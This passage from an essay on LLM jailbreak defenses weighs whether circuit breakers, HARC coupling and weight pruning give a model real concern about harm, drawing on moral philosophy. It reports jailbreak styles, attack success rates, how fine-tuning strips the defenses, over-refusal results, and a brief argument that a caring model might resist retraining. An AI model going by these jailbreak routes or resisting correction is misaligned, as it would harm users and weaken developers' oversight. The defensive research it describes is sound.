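with the first term computed on harmful text and the second on the text to preserve. At the start, the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. Minimizing the first term turns the copy's activations on harmful text away from the original's until they are perpendicular. The second term keeps everything else where it was. Over the course of training, *c*₁ falls to half its starting value and *c*₂ rises from zero to meet it.

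The loss does not specify where the harmful activations should go. In a space of four thousand dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a given one, so a vast number of destinations would satisfy the loss. Zou and colleagues mention sending the activations to the refusal direction but leave this for later work. The rerouted activations often grew much larger than the original ones. When the researchers started the model's reply with the first words of a harmful recipe, the activations were already diverging from the original model's during those words, from layer 10 upward.

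The result is usually broken text. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe the outputs as incoherent or nonsensical, and note that even attacks a judge counted as successful often ended in something like stuttering. The defense worked well against the attacks in the original study. The average success rate over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. For attacks that supplied the start of a harmful reply, the success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

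Circuit breakers are less clearly harm-keyed than Latent Guard, because no step computes a harm direction. But the model must still distinguish harmful text from text it should process as before. Its activations at layer 5 hardly changed, so the later layers presumably learned to respond to a difference already present in the early ones. That difference is a harm signal in the broad sense used here, though its content depends on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model was most robust on its own category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less well to other categories than training on a broad one. The choice of category should have mattered less if the model had been responding to harm in general.

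Simko and colleagues point out that the circuit-breaker loss neither gathers harmful activations in one place nor separates them from harmless ones. Their alternative does both. For harmful text, it minimizes

max(0, *d*(*h*′, *c*) − *d*(*h*′, *h*) + *m*),

where *d* is a distance, *c* is the average of the new harmful activations and *m* is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new activation is closer to the shared center *c* than to its old position, by at least *m*. A similar term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from *c*. The hope is that a common destination will produce uniform replies, such as refusals or warnings, instead of random failures. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success of attacks on the model's input activations from 29% with earlier methods of this kind to 5%.

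Zou and colleagues also compared rerouting with a detector trained on the same data. The detector read the activations at every token of the reply and, if it found harm, stopped the reply and substituted a refusal message. On five of the attack settings, the original Llama-3-8B complied 32.6% of the time. Rerouting reduced this to 3.1%. The detector achieved most of that reduction from outside the model, bringing compliance down to 6.8%, though it would probably have done worse if the attackers had known about it.

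### Coupling harm to refusal

HARC, the coupling method, gives harmful activity a definite destination. Chua and colleagues read two numbers from each prompt. The harm reading *a* is the cosine between the activations at the last token of the instruction and the harm direction. The refusal reading *r* is the cosine between the activations at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

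*L* = max(0, 0.5 − *a*) + max(0, 0.5 − *r*),

and for a harmless prompt it is

*L* = max(0, *a*) + max(0, *r*).

Each part is a hinge, meaning it is zero when the reading is on the right side of a threshold and grows steadily as the reading moves further onto the wrong side. Here is the arithmetic with invented readings.

| Prompt | *a* | *r* | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb request, stated plainly | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
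| Bomb request in a DAN prompt | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Bomb request hidden in code | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
| Cake request | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |

The DAN prompt already has a high harm reading, so training only has to raise its refusal reading. The cake request has a refusal reading above zero, and training lowers it.

No term in this loss compares the harm reading with the refusal reading. The refusal part for the DAN prompt is 0.40 because the prompt is labeled harmful, and it would still be 0.40 if the harm reading were zero. A loss such as max(0, *a* − *r*) would tie the readings together directly by penalizing the model on any prompt whose harm reading exceeded its refusal reading, whatever the label. Chua and colleagues say that their coupling is indirect. They recompute both directions every 200 steps and blend them with the old ones, and over many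 rounds the two readings begin to rise together on harmful prompts. After training, the harm and refusal directions were considerably more aligned in the layers the loss targeted.

The paper describes HARC as amplifying a harm signal that the model already has. One argument for this is that the loss supposedly has little effect on prompts whose activations are perpendicular to both directions, such as requests hidden in code. This doesn't follow from the formula, because the slope of a cosine *p* with respect to the activations *h* has length √(1 − *p*²)/|*h*|, which is greatest when *p* is zero. The loss therefore strongly affects those prompts if they are in the training data. The code attack more likely remained difficult to defend against because its prompts were not in that data. So in principle the same loss could teach a model to produce a high harm reading for anything its developers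 label harmful, even if the model had not registered any harm before.

A second pair of hinges applies to the reply. Chua and colleagues average the activations over its first 32 tokens and compare them with two more directions. To compute these, they needed harmful replies from a model that normally refuses, so they ablated its refusal direction and generated replies. For replies, the harm direction is the average over harmful replies minus the average over harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average over refusals minus the average over harmful replies. These hinges are meant to catch cases in which the harm signal appears only once the model has begun to write.

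The full loss also has two parts that involve no direction:

*L*(total) = *L*(prompt) + *L*(reply) + 10 · *L*(keep) + *L*(text).

*L*(keep) penalizes changes in the model's word probabilities on harmless requests. *L*(text) is ordinary refusal training, with target replies such as "I'm sorry".

Chua and colleagues tested the result with four jailbreaks: rewriting the request repeatedly, adding persuasion, setting the request inside nested fictions, and hiding it in code. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, and lower is better in both columns.

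| Method | Mean attack success | XSTest refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.109 |
| Fine-tuning on the same data, without coupling | 0.157 | 0.239 |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 0.488 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 0.100 |

CAST adds a refusal direction to the activations while the model runs. RepBend, which is related to circuit breakers, is safe mainly because it refuses nearly everything. The methods with lower attack success than HARC all refuse more harmless requests than HARC does.

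"Attack success" here measures how fully the model complied on average, not the share of attacks that worked. A language model graded each reply from 1 (declining) to 5 (complying fully), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.430 corresponds to an average grade of 2.7, and 0.092 to 1.4. A reply that gives only a warning and some general information gets a 2, so a model could score 0.25 without ever giving dangerous help.

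The method also worked on larger models, though its advantage in over-refusal disappeared. In Llama-3.1-70B, mean attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while refusals on XSTest rose slightly, from 0.048 to 0.065. In Qwen-2.5-72B, attack success fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but the refusal rate on a second set of over-refusal tests rose from 0.027 to 0.148.

To measure how much of the improvement comes from the harm signal, Chua and colleagues trained versions of the model with parts of the loss removed and tested them on three of the attacks. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.492. Training with refusal text and the penalty for changing harmless replies, but no coupling, lowered the score to 0.233. Adding coupling lowered it to 0.120. Ordinary refusal training with that penalty therefore accounted for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and about half in Qwen-2.5-7B.

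HARC therefore relies only partly on the harm signal. Its training on refusal text would make the model refuse more even if no harm direction had been found. No version tested used coupling without refusal text, so the experiments don't show whether coupling alone would make a model refuse. Adding coupling did improve robustness, and it also cut refusals on XSTest from 0.065 to 0.035 in Llama, so the model was not simply refusing more often. This is modest evidence for the concern reading, because a model whose refusals follow the harm in a request should be less likely to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words.

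The link is also easy to remove. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, as an attacker able to retrain it could. About 160 examples restored the original model's behavior in HARC, roughly as many as for ordinary fine-tuning. Circuit breakers resisted somewhat up to about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes. HARC alters a small part of the model's activity, so it preserves the model's other abilities but is easy for an attacker to reverse.

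The HARC experiment measured behavior, so it cannot show whether the harm signal survives this attack, as it survived the retraining by Zhao and colleagues. If it does, the model still registers harm as before, and the attack removes only what the engineers had attached to that signal.

### Removing the means to write harmful replies

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the weights a model needs to write harmful replies and set them to zero.

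They began with harmful replies written by a jailbroken copy of each model. The loss for a reply is *L* = −log *p*(reply | request), which is low when the model finds the reply likely. For each weight *W*, they computed the score

*I* = *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*

and averaged it over the replies. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by approximately −*I*. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.02. Then *I* is −0.01, and removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful reply less likely. The weights with the most negative scores are therefore the ones that contribute most to harmful replies. Many of them might also matter for ordinary writing, so the researchers calculated which weights were most important for harmless instructions and left those alone.

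The experimenters removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful compliance fell sharply across eight kinds of jailbreak. The models kept most of their other abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. The pruned models went back to refusing even when the experimenters had started the harmful answer for them. When the experimenters also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect.

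The pruned models could still recognize harm. Orgad and colleagues tested whether they could sort harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what made a request harmful. They often refused these tasks at first, but once the experimenters supplied the beginning of an answer, the models performed nearly as well as before pruning. Removing the weights for refusal also left the ability to write harmful replies intact, and vice versa.

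Pruning therefore makes a model safer without using its harm signal. The researchers used harmful examples to choose which weights to remove, but the defense then works whether or not the model registers harm. A pruned model could have a strong harm signal that plays no part in its failure to give bomb-making instructions.

The study's results also fit the forbidden-type hypothesis better than the injury hypothesis, at least for the weights that write the replies. Removing weights identified using only malware requests made the model worse at writing hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. These don't all involve physical injury, but developers tend to prohibit all of them. Pruning was also most selective in models that had been through alignment training. In OLMo-3-7B, researchers could impair harmful replies beyond the effect of refusal only from the preference-training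 stage onward. And the pruned models became more reluctant to answer harmless questions about money, a topic close to ones that models learn to refuse. The harm signal could still track something else, since the weights for recognizing harm are largely different from those for writing replies.

Orgad and colleagues present their work as a way to understand models, not as a defense ready for use. Fine-tuning the pruned model on harmful examples largely restored its ability to write harmful replies, though some of these replies looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. So the model had kept most of the knowledge, and pruning had disrupted its ability to put that knowledge into a reply.

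### Does the model itself act on the signal?

With Latent Guard, the software around the model acts on the harm signal. The model would still answer any bomb request it would have answered without the detector, but a program keeps the answer from reaching the user. This can be an excellent safeguard, but it is no evidence that the model cares about harm, because the model hasn't changed.

Engineers could make Latent Guard's detector part of the model itself. Its score is simple arithmetic, so they could build it into the model's last layer and have a high score force the next word to be "Sorry". It is hard to believe that this would bring the model closer to caring about anyone, because the forced "Sorry" would bypass the computation by which the model works out what to write. Whether the result of registering harm enters that computation is therefore a better criterion than whether the detector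 is inside the model.

Circuit breakers meet this criterion in a limited way. The rerouted activity passes through the later layers and affects every word that follows, but training gave it no meaning that those layers could use. The model typically becomes incoherent instead of responding to the harm with a refusal, a warning or a safer answer. The version by Simko and colleagues could come closer if its shared destination for harmful activity really leads to refusals.

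Of the four designs, only HARC trains the model to respond to harm with a behavior it already has. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the loss targeted layers 25 to 28. The harm and refusal directions became more aligned in those layers and the ones after them, but hardly changed in earlier layers. Early layers receive no input from later layers, even those of previous tokens, so the new alignment can influence them only through the words the model has already written. Most of the model's processing therefore stays much the same, and the coupling acts shortly before the model chooses its next word.

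It is also uncertain whether the harm signal causes refusal even there. The training rewarded a high harm reading and a high refusal reading on the same prompts, so a model could learn to recognize those prompts and raise each reading independently. To test for a real link, researchers could add the harm direction to the activations for harmless requests, as Zhao and colleagues did, both before and after coupling, and compare how much the refusal reading rises. The rise should be larger after coupling if the model has learned to act on the harm signal, but about the same if the two readings merely respond to the same prompts.

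## What caring about harm requires

Suppose researchers ran that test on a coupled model and found that the harm signal causes its refusals, such as declining to help with a bomb. It still wouldn't follow that the model cares about anyone, because there are many other reasons to avoid harming people. Immanuel Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges honest prices because a reputation for cheating would ruin his business. He treats his customers as fairly as a kind shopkeeper would.

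The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes caring as having another person's welfare as an ultimate goal, one pursued for its own sake. The shopkeeper, whose ultimate goal is profit, doesn't care in this sense. The definition is harder to apply to people whose ultimate goal is to do nothing wrong. They aren't selfish, and they may never hurt anyone, but it is unclear whether they care about the people they avoid hurting. A model trained to refuse whatever raises its harm signal is more like these people than like the shopkeeper.

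### Smith's fetishism argument

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith called a standing desire to do whatever is right a fetish. He was arguing against externalism, the theory that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and, without being irrational, have no motivation to do it. On that theory, the motivation has to come from a separate desire. Smith pointed out that when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation changes too. In his example, a lifelong libertarian loses an argument with a friend, concludes that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and becomes motivated to do so. The old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the new motivation, and Smith argued that externalists can explain it only by supposing that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right.

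The phrase "a desire to do what is right" is ambiguous. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer, 1997) explains the ambiguity with the sentence "I want a sloop". On the *de re* reading, I want a particular sloop, perhaps one I saw in the harbor. On the *de dicto* reading, I want to own a sloop, and the idea of a sloop is part of what I want. Someone who wants to do right *de re* wants to do particular things, such as comforting a friend, because of the features that make them right. Someone who wants it only *de dicto* wants to do whatever is right, and wants to comfort the friend only because doing so is right.

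Smith thought the de dicto desire was the wrong motive for a good person, and supported this with a case from Bernard Williams. A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he wants to save his wife only because he wants to do right and believes that saving her is right, he has what Williams called "one thought too many". According to Smith, good people care directly about their friends' welfare, about honesty and about people getting what they deserve.

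Howard, in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, offers one explanation of what is wrong with the de dicto desire to do what is right. Calling an act right may just mean that the moral reasons for it are strong enough, much as calling someone tall means that they have enough height. On this view, rightness is not itself one of those reasons, just as tallness does not itself have a height. Someone who wants rightness for its own sake therefore cares about the measure instead of the thing measured, which is what deserves concern. The same worry applies to a harm signal, which is at best a measure of harm.

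### Defenses of the motive

Lillehammer replied that the de dicto desire is often a good thing to have. He describes a woman who, during a phase when she is tired of her husband, meets someone charming at a party and could have an affair. She knows that it would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at the moment she doesn't care about them. Her general desire to do right stops her. In another of his cases, a father discovers that his son is a murderer who will face execution if the father goes to the police. The father judges that he should go, and goes. It would be strange to demand that he also directly want to send his son to his death.

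Lillehammer also noticed that, in Smith's argument, the voter changes his mind about a basic value but the man with the drowning wife doesn't, so the second example can't show how a good person's motivation follows a change in values. Someone who comes to believe that morality demands enormous sacrifices may need a general desire to do right until a more direct concern has had time to form.

Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adds a comparison with health, in which Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Nobody would say that she ought to directly desire the features that make food healthy. Those features also depend on circumstances, since leafy vegetables are good for most people but can be bad for someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. Bosco concludes that wanting something under a general description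 isn't a vice in itself, and that Smith needs a further argument to show that it is a vice in morality.

The comparison is helpful, though it shows something slightly different about signals. Haley uses the experts' list as evidence of what is healthy, so she would stop following it if she learned it was wrong. Someone who kept eating from the list after learning this would be attached to the list itself, which does look like a fetish.

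These replies make a good case that wanting to do right can be a decent motive. Jonas Olson, whose reply Bosco summarizes, compares it to a safety device that works when more direct concern runs out. But the replies don't show that wanting to do right amounts to caring about the person. Lillehammer's example depends on this difference, because the woman at the party does right by her husband while indifferent to how he feels. Developers could reasonably want such a safety device in a model, and could build it without making the model care about anyone.

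### Where a harm signal fits

A desire to "avoid whatever my harm signal marks" sounds like the attachment to the list. It would be worse than the motive Smith criticized, because someone who wants to do right will at least try to correct mistakes about what is right. An agent that wanted only to avoid what its signal marked would have no reason to care whether the signal was accurate, so it would write the timetable for poisoning someone's mother with paracetamol if the signal stayed low.

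However, this doesn't describe a coupled model very well. Training doesn't require the model to represent its own harm signal. The signal may be part of how the model registers a request rather than something it has an attitude toward, just as a person who steps out of the way of a bus is avoiding the bus and not the activity in their visual cortex. Latent Guard's program does follow the rule literally, but it only compares one number with zero, so it has no desires for the rule to describe.

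Howard's own proposal, which uses a third reading of such phrases identified by the linguist Janet Fodor, fits better. Jules tries a burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce and then craves any burger with those ingredients. Such burgers are called Big Kahuna burgers, but Jules doesn't think of them by that name and has no particular one in mind. It is still true that Jules wants a Big Kahuna burger, because the features that explain the craving are the ones that make something a Big Kahuna burger. Howard suggests that people can similarly want to do right by being drawn to acts because of the features that make them right, whether or not they think of those acts as right. Howard admits that this depends on controversial assumptions about what makes such descriptions of desire true.

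To apply this reading to a coupled model, we need to know which features of a request make the model refuse. If the injury hypothesis is correct, the model may decline the paracetamol timetable because it would injure someone, which is what makes the timetable harmful. If the forbidden-type hypothesis is correct, the model resembles a customer who craves anything in a Big Kahuna wrapper. That customer usually gets the right burger, but only because of how the restaurant wraps its food.

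It doesn't matter much here that engineers put the response in the model. Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, argues that Smith's objection is about what a desire is based on, not how it came about. In his example, Larry fell in love with his wife partly because he was attracted to chess players, but that doesn't make his wish to help her now a wish to help a chess player. Similarly, training on refusals could in principle leave a model with a direct concern for people, even though the developer wanted only refusals.

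All of this is about what the desire is for, which assumes that there is one. But a link between a harm reading and an apology may not be a desire or a concern at all.

### Accounts of caring

Some philosophical accounts of caring set a much higher bar than others. For Harry Frankfurt, whose essays include *The Importance of What We Care About*, caring is a matter of the will. Someone who cares about a friend wants the friend to do well and also wants to go on wanting this. If the desire began to fade, they would try to keep it alive, whereas most people would be content to let a craving for ice cream pass. Frankfurt also thought that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable, because they lose when it suffers and gain when it thrives.

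David Shoemaker argued in *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003) that to care about somebody is to be disposed to feel a range of emotions as that person's fortunes rise and fall. Agnieszka Jaworska developed a similar account in *Caring and Internality* (2007). A person who cares about a sick neighbor will typically fear for the neighbor before an operation, feel relief when it goes well, and be angry at a careless nurse. These emotions form a pattern over time, and all of them concern the same person. Jaworska argued that young children can care in this way before they can reflect on their own desires, which counts against Frankfurt's requirement.

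In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify caring with intrinsic desire, or wanting something for its own sake. They explain intrinsic desire by its role in learning. Wanting a friend to be safe consists in the thought of the friend's safety acting as a reward, meaning that it strengthens whatever tendencies led to it. Desires usually also move people to act and give them pleasure when satisfied, but on this account those are effects of the desire, so a completely paralyzed person can still want a friend to be safe.

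The accounts differ on whether caring requires feeling. Shoemaker and Jaworska hold that emotion is essential. If emotions have to be conscious, no measurement of behavior or activations described so far could establish that a model cares, however much engineers improved their defenses. If an emotion can instead be a pattern in how a system appraises events and responds to them, researchers can look for it. The "afraid" direction in Claude, which became more active as the dose of Tylenol increased, is one piece of such a pattern. To match Shoemaker's account, its activity would also have to track how a particular person is doing, falling when the ambulance arrives and rising again if the treatment fails.

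Frankfurt's account and Arpaly and Schroeder's both describe caring by what it does, so a system without feelings could in principle qualify. A coupled model still falls well short of both. Coupling doesn't give the model a desire to keep a desire, as Frankfurt requires. It also doesn't make anyone's safety act as a reward, as Arpaly and Schroeder require, because a loss computed from the developer's labels drives the learning. If the harm and refusal readings stayed the same, the loss would too, whether the model represented everyone in the training prompts as safe or as dead.

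### Signals that have control because of what they indicate

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a less demanding standard. A soprano singing at the right pitch can shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words has no effect on the glass. Dretske asked when the meaning of a state inside an animal or machine does help explain what the state causes.

Dretske's answer starts with indication. A state indicates a condition if it reliably occurs when that condition holds. Learning can then give the state control over a movement because of what the state indicates. For instance, a bird has a perceptual state that occurs when monarch butterflies are near. After the bird eats one and gets sick, that state makes it turn away from them. Learning gave the state this effect because it indicates monarchs, so what it indicates helps explain why the bird turns away. Dretske denied that inherited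 reflexes work like this. A moth swerves at the sound of a bat because of its genes, and what the sound indicates played no part in that moth's own development.

Coupling matches this account fairly closely. The harm signal existed before the training and indicated something about requests. The training then increased refusal on the prompts where that signal was supposed to be high. If the signal now controls refusal, training gave it that control because it goes with harm, at least as the prompt set defines harm. If the researchers had shuffled the labels, the model would have had no consistent relationship to learn. Once a state has the job of indicating harm, it can be wrong. A coupled model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process is mistaken about harm, just as the bird is mistaken when it avoids a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch.

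There are two reservations. First, the model may have learned to raise the harm and refusal readings separately, in which case the harm signal hasn't gained control of anything. Second, it matters who gave the harm signal its job. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on the furnace. The strip has this job because it indicates temperature, but only because an engineer knew that and wired it accordingly. Dretske regarded such functions as borrowed from the people who assign them. Latent Guard is like a thermostat in this sense. HARC is a mixed case, since engineers picked out the harm direction and wrote the loss, but the model learned the connection between that direction and refusal in its own weights.

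Even if coupling fits Dretske's account perfectly, the model might still not care about harm. Suppose a poisoner has learned to judge when a dose is lethal. The internal state that indicates a lethal dose controls when the poisoner stops pouring, and it does so because it indicates lethality. The poisoner therefore acts for a reason, namely that someone will die. Dretske's account explains how the fact that a dose is lethal can guide behavior, but not whether that behavior will be for or against the victim.

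Dretske explained that part with desires, which he took to be states that determine which outcomes reward the animal. Deaths rewarded the poisoner's learning, and recoveries might reward a nurse's. Coupling rewards a high refusal reading on prompts labeled harmful. This gives harm a consistent effect on behavior that usually protects people, but whether anyone was protected played no part in the learning.

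### A reflex that may grow into concern

A well-known theory of moral development treats a reflex as the beginning of concern, whereas the reflex reading assumes that a fixed response to an inner cue is separate from concern. The psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism, which Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of one of his books, describes as innate and shared by many mammals. Blair, Marsh and colleagues write in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* that a sad or frightened face was supposed to trigger bodily arousal, attention and a threat response that usually makes the observer freeze. The mechanism was thought to react to the distress alone, without information about whether violence was occurring.

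Moral concern then develops by association. A child who hits another child sees the other child cry, and finds the crying unpleasant. After this happens often enough, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. In the later version of their theory, Blair and colleagues attribute this learning to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, and attribute its use in decisions to a region of the frontal cortex.

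From about age three, children seem to distinguish harm from rule-breaking. They judge that hitting would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. In one experiment that Blair and colleagues describe, people heard about an act with a made-up name, "doing dool". They treated it as a moral offense if it made another person cry, and as a breach of convention if the teacher told off the person who did it. This is nearly the difference between the injury hypothesis and the forbidden-type hypothesis, and a harm signal that worked like the children's judgments would respond to the crying.

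Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, also explains why ordinary punishment teaches this lesson badly. Drawing on the psychologist Martin Hoffman, he notes that a parent who smacks a child is rarely there at the moment of the offense. The parent is the best predictor of the pain, so the child learns to fear the parent rather than to avoid hitting. The victim's distress teaches the lesson better because it is present at every offense.

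Refusal training is more like a parent's smack. Developers correct the model with labels, and no victim reacts to what it wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because every training example has a label while a parent isn't always present, so the model can form a reliable association. But that association is between a kind of request and the correct reply. If Blair's theory is right about children, a model would be more likely to develop something like concern if its training included how its actions affected people.

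### Nichols's objections

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that a response to distress is not enough for either moral judgment or concern. Blair and colleagues report his objection about judgment, which is that an earthquake causes great distress and people find it terrible, but nobody thinks it did wrong. Something else must therefore separate what is wrong from what is merely bad. In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) proposed that moral judgment depends on both an emotional response and a body of information about which acts are prohibited. He predicted that other prohibitions backed by strong emotions would seem more than conventional, even without a victim. In his experiment, people did treat disgusting acts such as spitting at the table more like moral offenses than like breaches of convention.

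Blair and colleagues replied that no list of prohibitions is necessary, because an act is wrong, and not just bad, when somebody intends the harm. To cover a drunk driver who kills five people, they count expected consequences as intended, which stretches the word "intend" quite far. Their reply also doesn't explain the spitting case unless disgust has a separate system, as they go on to suggest.

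Nichols's result could be relevant to the finding that steering a model with what is specific to adult content makes it say that a harmless request could cause harm. People also seem to moralize some prohibited things that hurt nobody. Since most humans react to both harm and prohibitions, it would be unfair to deny that a model represents harm because it also reacts to prohibitions.

To examine concern, Nichols considers in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology* someone who only catches other people's distress, as babies do when they cry at the sound of another baby crying. For such a person, a crying child would be like bad music from a stereo, and leaving the room would solve the problem as well as comforting the child. But the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments showed that adults often help even when they could easily leave. Nichols also imagines aliens who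 find human cries upsetting but don't believe that humans have minds. They might do a lot to stop the crying, but it would be odd to call them altruistic.

On Nichols's account, the aliens lack something fairly simple. Altruistic motivation requires attributing distress to someone else and having an emotional system that responds to it, but it doesn't require imagining the world from the other person's point of view. Nichols cites a 13-month-old who responded to a sad-looking adult by offering a beloved doll. The child was probably wrong about what comforts adults, but offered the doll because the adult seemed sad. In another study, parents pretended to hit a finger with a toy hammer. Few children in any group offered comfort, but autistic children, who tend to have difficulty taking another person's perspective, did so as often as the others.

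This sets a lower bar for models than one might expect. Models can represent that someone else is in pain, which is roughly the attribution Nichols requires. But there is no evidence so far that this representation is related to the harm signal, and the only comparison found their directions almost unrelated.

### Doubts about the evidence from psychopathy

Blair supported his theory with studies of psychopaths, who often harm others without remorse. If moral concern develops from the response to distress, people who lack that response should not develop the concern. In a 1995 study, he reported that psychopaths were less likely than other offenders to distinguish moral offenses from conventional ones. In a 1997 study, 18 psychopathic men showed weaker skin responses than other men to pictures of crying faces, but normal responses to threatening pictures such as a shark's mouth.

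In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris argues that the first finding is unreliable. The 1995 study included only ten psychopaths, and six of them accounted for the result. They treated conventional rules as moral ones, an error Blair hadn't expected. They may have done this because they were confined to an institution and wanted to seem especially upright. According to Sackris, every later attempt to replicate the result failed. A 2020 review of 25 years of research, by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, concluded that psychopaths seem as capable of moral judgment as other people.

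These are serious problems for the claim that moral judgment depends on a response to distress. They are less damaging to the claim that concern depends on one, because someone can correctly judge that an act is wrong and not be moved by it. Sackris mentions researchers who think psychopaths are like this, though he doubts that such a narrow emotional deficit is possible. If those researchers are right, psychopaths resemble the model that registers harm in a DAN prompt and complies anyway. The evidence from toddlers also doesn't depend on any study of psychopaths.

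A reflex and concern can coexist, and concern may well begin as a reflex, so a coupled model's automatic response to harm is not by itself a reason to deny that it cares. But Blair's reflex starts as a response to somebody's distress and spreads to the many acts that cause it, while coupling starts with a class of requests and leads to refusal. Coupling would have to develop in several further ways before the comparison with a child supported the view that the model cares about harm.

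### Four conditions

The accounts of caring disagree in many ways, but together they suggest four conditions for a harm-keyed defense to amount to concern. The *object* of the response should be what happens to the person, not a rule or a mark that tends to accompany it. Registering harm should have the right *role*, counting against an action because of what it indicates, not for the sake of something else. The concern should have *breadth*, producing different conduct in different circumstances. It should also have a *place in the agent*, lasting over time and affecting the agent's other aims. We can judge whether a defense meets these conditions without settling whether models have feelings. Anyone who thinks caring requires feeling can treat them as necessary but not sufficient.

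A defense can be no more about harm than the signal it relies on, and the signal behind Latent Guard and HARC seems to reflect a good deal of what is prohibited. Circuit breakers are similarly limited by their training examples. A pruned model's safety doesn't depend on the harm signal, so it can't express concern about harm or anything else.

HARC comes closest to meeting the condition on role, if the harm signal does control its refusals. But its coupling loss treats a harm reading of 0.5 on a harmful prompt as no worse than one of 0.9, so it does not teach the model to give more weight to a dose that would kill than to one that would cause nausea. Someone who cares about a patient makes that distinction, and also accepts some harms for the patient's benefit, as a surgeon does when operating.

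The defenses do worst on breadth. Suppose a user writes that their mother has taken 12 grams of paracetamol since yesterday, feels fine, and wants to go to bed. She is in serious danger and needs to go to a hospital now, even without symptoms. A refusal would be one of the worst possible replies, and so would the broken text that circuit breakers tend to produce. Removing the weights that produce harmful replies would not make the model respond more urgently. The right response here is to help, and none of these defenses trains a model to do that.

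HARC could make this case worse in one respect, because its loss pushes the harm reading to zero or below on prompts labeled harmless. A developer would presumably give the mother's request that label, since it is acceptable. If the training set contains many requests like hers, the model learns to register less harm in situations where somebody is badly hurt. It would still answer the question, perhaps well, using its medical knowledge. But its harm signal would become less a measure of injury and more a marker of what it should refuse. A developer who wanted the signal to represent injury would need to leave the harm reading alone on such prompts and train down only the refusal reading.

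HARC's link between the harm signal and refusal is confined mostly to late layers and is easy to train away, so it looks more like an add-on than a settled concern of the model. Ease of removal isn't conclusive, though, because a brain injury can change what a person cares about without showing that they never cared. An effect of the harm signal on the model's planning, such as which facts it checks before it acts, would be stronger evidence of concern. The agents that never opened the email with the evidence of harm showed no habit of checking, although they hadn't been through coupling.

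On Frankfurt's account, an agent that cares about people also wants to keep caring about them, so it has a motive to resist retraining that would weaken its concern. Developers might not welcome this, because they need to be able to correct a model, especially when its idea of harm may be partly a list of prohibited topics. Jaworska's account and Arpaly and Schroeder's don't require an agent to want to keep caring, so on either of them a model could in principle care about people and still let its developers change it.

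## The harm signal as trigger, as goal and as something to avoid

The condition on role is the hardest of the four conditions for concern to check, because the same concept can affect the choice of actions in very different ways. When the harm signal is a *trigger*, anything that pushes it past a threshold is stopped. When harm is part of the agent's *goal*, the agent ranks the available plans by how much harm it expects them to do and picks the one with the least. When the signal is *something to avoid*, the agent acts to keep its own harm reading low. It might do so by preventing harm or by avoiding evidence of it, just as a person who cannot bear other people's suffering might give money to a famine appeal or switch off the news.

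All three roles lead the model to refuse when somebody asks for help building a bomb. They lead to different behavior when a situation is already dangerous and the model could make it safer.

### A child who has swallowed pills

Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has just swallowed some of a grandparent's heart tablets, and asks what to do. The model could refuse because the question is about an overdose. It could give a bare answer, stating only how much of the drug is dangerous for a child of that weight. Or it could give a guided answer, telling the parent to call a poison helpline at once, or an ambulance if the child is drowsy, having a seizure or struggling to breathe. It would also tell the parent not to make the child vomit and to keep the packet for the doctors.

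The figures below are invented. The harm reading is the level of the harm signal, from 0 to 1, when the model considers sending each reply. Expected injury, in points, is the probability of death or permanent damage times 100, plus the probability of an illness with full recovery times 10. For the refusal, that gives 0.04 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 = 7.

| Reply | Harm reading | Chance of death or permanent damage | Chance of illness with recovery | Expected injury |
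| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 4% | 30% | 7.0 |
| Bare answer | 0.45 | 2% | 20% | 4.0 |
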